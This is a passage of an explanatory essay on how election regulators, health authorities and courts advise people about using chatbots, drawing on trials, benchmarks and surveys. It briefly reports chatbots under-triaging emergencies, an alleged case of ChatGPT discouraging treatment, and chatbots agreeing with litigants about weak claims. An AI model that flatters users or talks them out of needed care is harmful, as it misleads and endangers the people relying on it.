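Van der Burgt wanted chatbots to refuse requests for voting advice, as they already refuse to help with improvised weapons. Thorsten Thiel, a political scientist at the University of Erfurt, had discussed the same idea in a German warning, AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*. He said that blocks and links to outside sources were the right approach in principle, but that the companies were not doing enough.

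In March 2026 the Dutch government told parliament that the interior ministry had met Anthropic and OpenAI and would stay in contact with them about reliable information on the election process. Google had reconfirmed that its search engine would refer users to the official site elkestemtelt.nl. Such referrals help with voting logistics, but the government did not report that any company had promised not to advise people on whom to vote for.

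In *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), interior minister Heerma answered that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable or opaque AI voting aids. He said the government had always stayed out of voting guides to remain neutral in elections, and that he was investigating whether that should change. Such a change is difficult because a government that approves voting guides gains some influence over how voters compare the parties, including the governing ones.

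European law may offer another route. The regulator argued that AI systems giving voting advice should meet the requirements for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, including accuracy and consistency. Heerma confirmed that systems used to influence how people vote are high-risk under the act. It is less clear whether general chatbots belong in that category because, as the regulator wrote, nobody developed them as voting aids. In March 2026 the Netherlands was still drafting the law it needed to enforce the act, so Heerma relied on talks with the companies and on making voters more aware of the risks.

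By then, according to local media, AI-generated voting guides for the municipal elections in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen were giving false information, and one had recommended parties that were not standing. One such site, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its creator took it offline. Heerma concluded that a language model's answers are unreliable even under very strict instructions. A few badly made websites are not enough to prove that, but they do show that a company could block voting advice in its own chatbot while its model still gave it through someone else's website.

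The regulator apparently repeated its test for these elections. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by Beeble, a company that sells encrypted email, reports that the regulator tried five chatbots and found that fewer than 1 percent of their recommendations named a specific local party. That is plausible, because models have little text to learn from about a party that exists in only one town. But the post gives no sample size and doesn't explain its ratings of the individual chatbots, so the figure is weak evidence.

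The Electoral Council's newsletter asked municipalities to tell residents about the risks of AI voting guides. Heerma's own advice was milder than the regulator's. He told voters to treat any voting guide as one aid among several and also to follow debates, read party programmes and talk to other people. Brandl also ended by encouraging Danes to use chatbots "critically and with caution", although her university, in the headline announcing the study, had told them not to use chatbots for political advice at all. Ministerie van BZK's *Kamerbrief evaluatie verkiezingen en inzet weerbare democratische rechtsstaat* (2026), a note on the government's review of the elections, recorded that Dutch voters had made more use of AI voting aids and that research had begun into how to build democratic values into AI applications.

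## Health authorities and patients who ask chatbots

The Dutch regulator could send voters to a free guide that takes minutes to complete. Health authorities want people to see a doctor instead of asking a chatbot, but a patient may be unable to afford a doctor or may have to wait weeks for an appointment. A warning against chatbots may therefore help patients who can easily see a doctor but harm those who can't.

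### What health authorities advise

In January 2026 Egypt's Ministry of Health and Population warned the public not to rely on AI applications for medical diagnosis. Its spokesperson, Hossam Abdel Ghaffar, said the tools lack clinical expertise and can produce "digital hallucinations", which could lead to a wrong diagnosis or an unsafe drug. According to Al-Ahram Online's *Egypt’s health ministry cautions public over AI-based medical diagnoses*, the ministry also urged citizens to get health information only from official sources and accredited professionals, which would rule out chatbots for much more than diagnosis. It suggested its own digital platforms instead, and a 24-hour hotline, 105, that connects callers with licensed doctors.

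Malaysia's health ministry gave milder advice in July. The Star's *Consult your doctor, not AI chatbots* reported the ministry's view that AI may be useful for general health information, but that people should not "solely rely" on it to diagnose illnesses, decide whether they need treatment or buy medicines. The word "solely" makes this conditional advice, since someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and then asks a pharmacist has complied. The headline makes it sound like abstention advice. The ministry had received no complaints about serious outcomes such as misdiagnosis or delayed treatment, but cautioned that this did not prove there was no risk. Such cases, like those of misinformed voters, would be hard to detect.

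ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of the ten most significant health technology hazards of 2026. Sudden loss of access to electronic systems came second, and substandard and falsified medical products third. The evidence in ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* consists of examples, which show what can go wrong but not how often. One chatbot wrongly approved placing a surgical electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, which could have caused burns, and others invented body parts.

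Despite the ranking, ECRI does not tell people to stop using chatbots. It advises them to learn the tools' limits and always verify the answers with a knowledgeable source. For a medical question, that source is often the doctor the patient could not reach. ECRI expects rising costs and hospital and clinic closures to lead more patients to use chatbots instead of getting professional advice.

Guidance for doctors is separate from guidance for patients because a medical licensing board can discipline doctors but has no authority over patients. A doctor who treats a patient on a chatbot's suggestion is still responsible for the treatment, much as a lawyer is for a filing. ECRI separately recommends that health systems set up AI governance committees, train clinicians and audit the tools regularly. Tanatarova (2026) reported in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* that a draft bill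 in Utah would settle who is legally responsible when an AI error harms a patient.

Individual doctors mostly give patients conditional advice, which is sensible for people who have an appointment. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a post for the American Academy of Family Physicians (a professional society, not a regulator), Lin recommends chatbots for low-stakes tasks such as translating jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for a visit. Naheed Ali, a physician in Miami, told Tanatarova that AI was useful before an appointment but "a poor place to end one", and that nobody should use it to change their medication without asking a pharmacist or doctor.

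### The Oxford trial

The trial most often cited in favour of such warnings took place in 2024 and is reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,298 adults in the UK were each asked to assess up to two medical scenarios as if they were at home with the symptoms.

Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario suggested. Participants then had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice.

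The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which means they named one in no more than 48 percent of responses. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing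 the level of care. About 43 percent of all those choices were right, compared with 20 percent for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

Choosing the right level of care matters more than naming the condition. Someone with a bleed around the brain needs an ambulance or an emergency department, and the staff there can make the diagnosis. The trial showed no sign that chatbots led people to choose the wrong level of care more often than a web search did, but with groups of 600, it could easily have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points in either direction.

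Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the study, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The trial supports that warning, but it equally supports the same warning about searching, because participants misjudged the level of care needed about as often with chatbots as with whatever they used instead. A participant who followed a warning and searched instead would have understood the possible causes better but would have been no more likely to go to the right place for care.

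### Where the conversations failed

The models knew far more than their users got out of them, and the transcripts show two points at which the information was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
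| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. A doctor would have interviewed the patient, because patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter. Some participants also narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

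Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients how urgently to seek care, describes a related problem in which an answer combines self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, leaving the reader unsure which to act on even though each part may be medically correct.

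The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain. GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two participants who described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, with a stiff neck, and the model told them to go to the emergency room. It told the other to rest in a dark room and consider painkillers. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) printed both replies.

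Developers would not have found these problems with their usual tests. Some models scored above 80 percent on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 percent of the people using them got the matching scenario right. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the human participants did. The simulated results for each scenario also did not predict the human results.

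The human participants were also pretending to be patients. They earned £2.25 for working from a written description, and if a chatbot asked about something the description left out, they couldn't answer. Real patients can check whether their neck is stiff, but they may also be frightened or in pain, so it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse.

### Newer models and real patients

Developers have since replaced all three models in the Oxford trial. Given the full facts, those models chose the right level of care only 56.3 percent of the time. Their successors should do better, but they still can't account for symptoms that users don't mention. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but doubted that people using them would necessarily do better.

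Google tested whether a chatbot can fix this by asking more questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of five possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was on average 27.57 percent higher. A list counted as accurate if it included the diagnosis the participant later reported receiving from a health professional. A fixed list of standard medical questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

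The interviewing versions listed the right diagnosis roughly three times in four. In a subset of 517 cases, the chatbot was also more accurate than doctors who read the same conversations but couldn't ask their own questions. This is strong evidence that better design recovers much of the information that the Oxford participants left out. But the study did not test whether users chose the right level of care, and it had no group that used a search engine or an NHS-style website. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, so the results provide little evidence about people who never saw a doctor.

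In another Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the use that Lin and Ali recommend. The participants were 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's visit. One group used Gemini 2.5 Flash with minimal instructions, and a second group used the same model with instructions to gather the patient's history, explain what to expect and draw up a list of questions. Afterward, 73.8 percent of the second group felt prepared, compared with 57.0 percent of the first. Doctors who did not know the study's design judged 67.2 percent of the second group's conversations comprehensive, compared with 50.6 percent of the first group's, and rated both groups' conversations highly for safety.

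The patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the doctors', so people who felt well prepared had not necessarily had the better conversation. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health consider the information helpful. The information may be helpful, but users' satisfaction is poor evidence that it is.

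In a study at one hospital, a Google chatbot took the medical histories of 98 patients while doctors watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3 percent. People who ask a chatbot at home also have no doctor watching.

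None of these studies gave a 2026 model to members of the public and compared their decisions with those of people using other sources, as the Oxford trial did with 2024 models. Apple began a study of its own health chatbot in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026). Until someone repeats the Oxford trial with current chatbots, nobody can say with confidence how often their users go to the right place for care.

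### How often an answer could cause severe harm

Tests of current models without patients are more common. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice. Three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9, according to whether the benefit would outweigh the harm. Recommending a dangerous action or omitting a vital one counted as a severe error only if all three doctors agreed.

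In the latest version, which includes tests from mid-2026, models made a potentially severe error in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest an essential test. Clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest error rates. Wu and colleagues also scored doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than for any model they evaluated.

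These figures don't measure how often patients come to harm. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The questions also came from doctors, who had already decided what was relevant and included items such as laboratory values. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap", in which most tests begin after somebody has turned a vague complaint into a well-described case. Patients start with the vague complaint, so a model's error rate could be considerably higher for them than in this test.

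Comparing chatbots with doing nothing is still useful, because some patients would otherwise do nothing. But the comparison favours the chatbots, because it assumes that someone will carry out their recommendations. A patient can go to an emergency department on a chatbot's advice but can't order a blood test or write a prescription.

Wu and colleagues also ran a trial in April 2026 with 101 practising doctors and GPT-5.4. Each doctor wrote management plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any tool they liked. The doctors scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than many AI systems working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. The Oxford participants had also overlooked correct suggestions, so the problem persisted even with a much better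 model and expert users. Unlike the Oxford participants, the doctors did benefit from the chatbot.

### Emergencies that sound mild

For patients, the most dangerous error is usually under-triage, or advising less urgent care than the patient needs. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health for this error soon after OpenAI launched it in January 2026 (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions and submitted each in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

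News reports and doctors' blogs have repeated the 52 percent figure, but it comes from only two scenarios. One was an asthma attack that several doses of a rescue inhaler had not relieved, and it accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 5 of 32 responses. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it made no such error in 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, the rate is 33 in 192, or 17 percent. Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is typical.

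ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with well-known symptoms but missed ones where the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In the asthma case, it identified rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A patient would find this error hard to catch because the explanation sounds careful. In borderline cases, its recommendation changed 13.3 percent of the time when the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3 percent when it did not.

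ChatGPT Health also handled suicidal thoughts inconsistently. It has a banner that directs people to a crisis line. When the researchers described a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses if the description contained only symptoms, but in none if it also included normal laboratory results. This is a failure of the product's safeguards rather than its medical knowledge, and a company could fix it without a better model.

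Critics have questioned the test's format. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the product pick one of four levels of urgency, and they acknowledge that an open conversation might have produced more hedged advice, such as going to hospital if the breathing got worse. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the measured failure to such choices. The objection has some force, but a patient with severe asthma also has to choose whether or not to go to hospital now.

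*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) later tested three newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 4.7 percent of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3 percent and Grok 4.1 in 13.3 percent. In high-risk cases the rates rose to 8, 16 and 22 percent. The scenarios differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so the lower rates do not show that chatbots have improved. They do suggest that the 52 percent figure is a poor guide to how current chatbots generally handle serious breathing problems.

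There is less evidence about the substitutes. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British service for urgent but not life-threatening problems. Both chatbots advised hospital for all five emergencies. The NHS checker did so for four and advised a call with a nurse for the fifth, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. The chatbots were too cautious about a kidney infection. Five emergencies are too few to rank the three tools, but the NHS checker was not clearly safer.

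### Who asks, and why

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 American adults in February and March. In the past year, 32 percent had asked a chatbot for health information or advice, 80 percent had asked a health professional and 68 percent had used a search engine. Most people who ask chatbots therefore probably use them in addition to their doctor.

The most common major reason for asking was speed, given by 65 percent of users. Forty-one percent wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. About one in five named the cost of care, and a similar share had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. The lack of a provider or appointment was a major reason for 38 percent of users under 30, compared with 6 percent of those aged 50 and over. Cost was a major reason for 32 percent of users with household incomes below $40,000.

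A larger survey by West Health and Gallup found an even steeper difference by income. Raynes and Maese reported in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 32 percent of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2 percent in households earning $180,000 or more. Overall, 59 percent used it for research before seeing a doctor. One in five had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past, which a warning about accuracy doesn't address.

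Fourteen percent of recent users said that an AI answer had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese estimated that this represents 14 million adults, which seems too high. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) put the number of adults who use AI for health at just over 66 million, and 14 percent of that is about 9 million. Either figure would include people who were right to stay at home. The survey did not cover what happened to people after they skipped a visit, so it can't show how often skipping one did harm.

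Seeing a GP is free in Britain, but people still turn to chatbots because of delays. King's College London surveyed 2,093 UK adults in March 2026 and found that one in seven had used a chatbot instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. King's Health Partners (2026) reports that 46 percent did so for convenience, 25 percent because they had been waiting too long for NHS services, and 39 percent because they were unsure whether their problem was serious enough for a GP. The Oxford participants usually got that kind of question wrong, with or without a chatbot. According to Patient Safety Learning, about a fifth of those who had turned to a chatbot decided against seeking a consultation because of something it told them. That would be roughly 3 percent of all adults.

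One patient quoted in Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) said, "The earliest appointment was in 12 days, so I went to ChatGPT for advice". Another asked ChatGPT after getting no useful advice from NHS 111. Some people ask chatbots even though they have a doctor. AP (2026) described Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who takes weight-loss injections and consults ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of calling her doctor.

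### The same warning with and without a doctor

Davis and the patient with the 12-day wait might read the same warning. Davis could follow it by making a phone call, but the other patient would have to search the web, try a hotline or wait.

The table gives a rough calculation of how much this matters for 100 people who have a doctor and 100 who do not, if all of them follow a warning and stop asking a chatbot. A failure is ending up with the wrong level of care. The failure rate for a web search is 57 percent because about that share of the Oxford participants chose wrongly. All the other numbers are invented.

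| What people do instead | Failure rate | With a doctor: people (failures) | Without a doctor: people (failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak to a doctor | 10% | 90 (9) | 20 (2) |
| Search the web | 57% | 0 (0) | 50 (28.5) |
| Wait | 60% | 10 (6) | 30 (18) |
| Total | | 100 (15) | 100 (48.5) |

If the chatbot would have failed 57 percent of them, as in the Oxford trial, the warning prevents 42 failures among those with a doctor and 8.5 among those without. If a newer chatbot fails only 30 percent, the warning prevents 15 failures among those with a doctor but causes 18.5 extra failures among those without. As chatbots improve, the warning first becomes harmful to the people with the worst alternatives.

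The calculation probably overstates the benefit for people who have a doctor, because many of them would have seen the doctor anyway. In the KFF survey, 58 percent of those who used AI for physical health later followed up with a professional. If 58 of the 100 people in the calculation had done so, and the doctor had corrected the chatbot's mistakes as reliably as in the table, the warning would prevent about 15 failures instead of 42. The warning might also leave those 58 people less prepared for their visits, since the study by Tan and colleagues suggests that a well-designed chatbot helps patients prepare.

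For people without a doctor, the warning's effect depends on whether it comes with a better option. Suppose it gives a hotline number, and 50 of the 100 now reach a doctor instead of 20, while 30 search and 20 wait. Their failures fall from 48.5 to about 34, so the warning now helps them if the chatbot fails more than 34 percent of the time. Egypt's hotline could have this effect if doctors answer it promptly. ECRI's advice to verify answers with a knowledgeable source is less useful to someone who has nobody to ask.

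The advice should also depend on what the chatbot recommends. Wrongly sending someone to a doctor wastes a visit, but wrongly telling them to wait can be fatal. A patient who has been wrongly reassured is also less likely to discover the error in time. A Florida man who survived a blood clot in his lungs is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment. The evidence therefore supports a narrow warning that people should not let a chatbot talk them out of care they were about to seek. Davis could follow this advice and still ask ChatGPT to explain a side effect.

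People who cannot get medical care need different help. A health authority could tell them which symptoms always require an ambulance or an emergency department, whatever the chatbot's answer, and suggest that they give the chatbot their full history and ask what else it needs to know. This is harm-reduction advice, based on the assumption that they will use a chatbot anyway. Nobody has yet tested these instructions on patients using a current chatbot, though the Fitbit study suggests that the questions matter. A cheaper or earlier appointment would help most of these patients more than any version of this advice.

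## Courts and people who represent themselves

A tenant facing an eviction case has a deadline, and the court can rule against a tenant who does nothing. According to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025), Americans file 20 million civil cases a year, and in 75 percent of them at least one party has no lawyer. Many of these cases are evictions, debt claims and foreclosures, and many defendants lose by default because they never appear.

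### When the substitute is a lawyer

Americans have no right to a lawyer in civil cases. Colbert (2026) writes in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* that representing themselves is an economic decision for millions of people. When institutions tell them to ask a lawyer instead of a chatbot, they have no lawyer to ask. People can also fail to find a lawyer for reasons other than money. According to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son. None would take the case, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI.

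Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, offer a simple model of this choice. All three work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI. In their model, a person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter. Let v be the value of winning, p the lawyer's fee, l the chance of winning with a lawyer, s the chance without one, d the cost of drafting the papers oneself, and a the share of that cost that AI saves. Going alone is the best choice when

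(1 − a)d / s ≤ v ≤ (p − (1 − a)d) / (l − s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60 percent of the time, while a person alone wins 20 percent of the time and spends $2,000 worth of effort on drafting. Without AI, people represent themselves when their claims are worth between $10,000 and $20,000. They drop smaller claims and hire a lawyer for larger ones. If a chatbot halves the drafting effort, the range widens to between $5,000 and $22,500.

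If a court persuaded all these people to give up chatbots, those with claims above $20,000 would go back to hiring lawyers, and those with claims below $10,000 would go back to not suing. The example assumes that the chatbot doesn't affect the chance of winning. If its mistakes cut that chance from 20 to 10 percent, going alone makes sense only for claims between $10,000 and $18,000, a narrower range than before AI. Litigants who don't know about the mistakes will still act as if the range had widened.

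### The rise in federal filings

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. They found that self-represented litigants accounted for about 11 percent of cases from fiscal year 2005 to 2022 and 16.8 percent in 2025. Some accounts, such as *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* (Goren 2026), put the share at nearly one in five. That figure matches a second set of court records, in which the share rose from about 14 to 19.9 percent. The share rose by about six percentage points in both sets, so comparing the 11 percent from one with the "one in five" from the other exaggerates the increase.

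Self-represented litigants filed 41,490 cases in 2025, up from an average of 23,210 a year. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that most of the newcomers had not dismissed their lawyers, although new clients could have replaced people who did. Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs, and the number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. The study therefore describes people who choose to sue and shows little about tenants and debtors who have to defend themselves, mostly in state courts.

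Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into two halves according to how often people had gone without a lawyer before ChatGPT. The self-represented share rose sharply in the half where this was common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely changed in the other half, which includes patents and product liability. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual figure from before AI, so a change in one court's rules cannot explain the trend.

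They also ran 200 complaints from each year through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 36 (18 percent) of the 200 from early 2026. The samples include complaints by lawyers, so 18 percent is not the share of self-represented people who use AI.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers only self-represented plaintiffs in two large categories of federal case. About 14 percent of the complaints they had written without a court form since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI beyond the level in older complaints. The share may now be higher in state courts. Stanford researchers found such signs in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

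### How much of the rise comes from AI

Shah and Levy argue that the pattern is hard to explain unless AI played some part, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so they had no unaffected group for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues used prisoners as a comparison group. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. Prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots, so the result fits the AI explanation. But rising household debt would also affect people outside prison more, so this comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of the economy.

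Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* puts more weight on the economy in explaining the rise in filings. It notes that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, while households were falling behind on their debts. Federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf also withdrew in 2025, which may have left some of those people to sue for themselves.

The second point is stronger than the first. People who fall behind on debts mostly become defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Financial trouble can also lead people to sue, for example over credit or foreclosure, but the Great Recession had a smaller effect. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that self-represented filings rose then too, and court data show an increase of nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013. Georgetown Law finds a 42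 percent rise from 2008 to 2012 in Shah and Levy's data. The 2025 figure is 79 percent above the long-run average. AI therefore probably explains a good part of the increase, but nobody has shown how much.

Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, partly because researchers have found that they wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that it rarely mistakes human legal prose for AI writing. But the archive those complaints came from contains relatively few by self-represented people, so Pangram may still make more mistakes with their writing.

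### How the cases ended

Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

The percentages changed little, but the number of cases roughly doubled. Settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. If AI brought these extra people to court, several hundred of them each quarter got a settlement they might not otherwise have had, but more of them spent time and a $405 filing fee on a case that a judge dismissed. The records don't show what the settlements were worth.

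Complaints that look AI-written do somewhat worse than others. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of other freely written complaints, and that the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often. These complaints cited more legal authorities and more often came from people who appeared to be suing for the first time. The study doesn't establish whether chatbots made the complaints worse or people with weak claims were more likely to use chatbots.

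Cohen-Sasson suggested to Law360 Pulse that AI removes two things that used to discourage people from suing. Drafting a complaint took a lot of work, and a lawyer might have told them that their case was weak, whereas chatbots tend to agree with their users. If that is right, a chatbot that cited every case correctly could still encourage people to bring hopeless claims.

Some people with good claims also lose. James Tyminski, an Ohio lawyer who represents defendants, described a woman who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski believes she would have recovered something with a lawyer. Zhong, however, has partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of his suits. Self-represented plaintiffs rarely did well before chatbots either. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more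 pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which they lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017.

### Alaska's traffic lights

The Alaska Court System first tried to teach litigants about AI directly. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) summarises a webinar in which Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, described the attempt. Her team wanted to sort uses of AI into traffic-light categories, from safer to riskier, and give examples of good prompts.

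Several drafts failed, for two reasons. The same use could be low-risk or high-risk depending on the context. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to explain an eviction notice risks little if they are seeing a legal aid worker that afternoon, but could lose their home if they rely on the answer and miss a hearing. It was also hard to write sample prompts without seeming to endorse a tool or steering people towards results the court couldn't guarantee.

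The team then decided to train clerks, librarians and self-help centre staff, whom litigants already ask for help. When someone arrives with a draft written by AI, the suggested opening is "Many people are exploring AI tools right now", followed by an offer to discuss how the tools fit the court's requirements. Staff then explain why court papers need extra care and direct the person to the court's own resources. They assume that a faulty document is an honest attempt to comply.

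A conversation with court staff deals with the problem of context, because a clerk can see which case the person has and when the next deadline falls. But it helps only people who talk to staff before they file. Staff can also generally give legal information but not legal advice, so they can explain a form but can't tell someone that a claim is too weak to pursue. Nobody appears to have measured whether these conversations lead to better filings.

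### What other courts tell litigants

*How to talk to your court users about AI*, from the National Center for State Courts, similarly instructs court staff across the United States to welcome questions about AI, find out how the person is using it, explain any court rule on the subject, and help correct drafts as far as their role allows.

California's appellate courts wrote the kind of public list that Alaska gave up on. California Courts' *Using AI for Your Court Case?* tells litigants that AI may help them draft court papers, explain legal words, understand the steps in a case and organise their thoughts before seeing a lawyer. It attaches the same conditions to all these uses rather than sorting them by risk. Litigants should make sure the court allows AI, double-check everything, ask for sources and read them, and keep private information out of the chatbot. The courts state in a disclaimer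 that they do not recommend any AI product. This conditional advice avoids Alaska's difficulty by leaving litigants to judge the risk of their own situation.

The instruction to double-check everything is hard to follow without legal training. A litigant can easily find out whether a case exists, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so from the nonprofit Free Law Project. It takes more knowledge to tell whether a real case supports the argument, or whether the argument harms the person making it.

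California also tells people to talk to a lawyer, but it adds the court's self-help centre, which people who can't afford a lawyer can use instead. Some litigants draft with AI and pay a lawyer only to review the result. Shah and Levy reproduce a Reddit guide by an immigration applicant who had Microsoft's Copilot draft a petition against a delayed decision, then paid a lawyer $150 to review it. Online groups shared instructions of this kind, and self-represented filings in Vermont, a popular place to file such petitions, rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024. A court could usefully tell people that a lawyer may review a draft for far less than they would charge to take on the whole case.

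In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance of October 2025 is written for judges rather than litigants. It accepts that a chatbot may be the only help some litigants get and that they can rarely check its answers themselves. A judge who suspects that a litigant has used one can ask what checks they made and remind them that they are responsible for what they submit. By then the litigant has usually filed the document, whereas California's page can reach people while they are still writing.

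None of these four institutions tells litigants not to use chatbots. Courts deal every day with people who have no lawyer, which may be why they are more reluctant than health ministries to recommend a professional and offer no other advice.

### The case for restricting AI in filings

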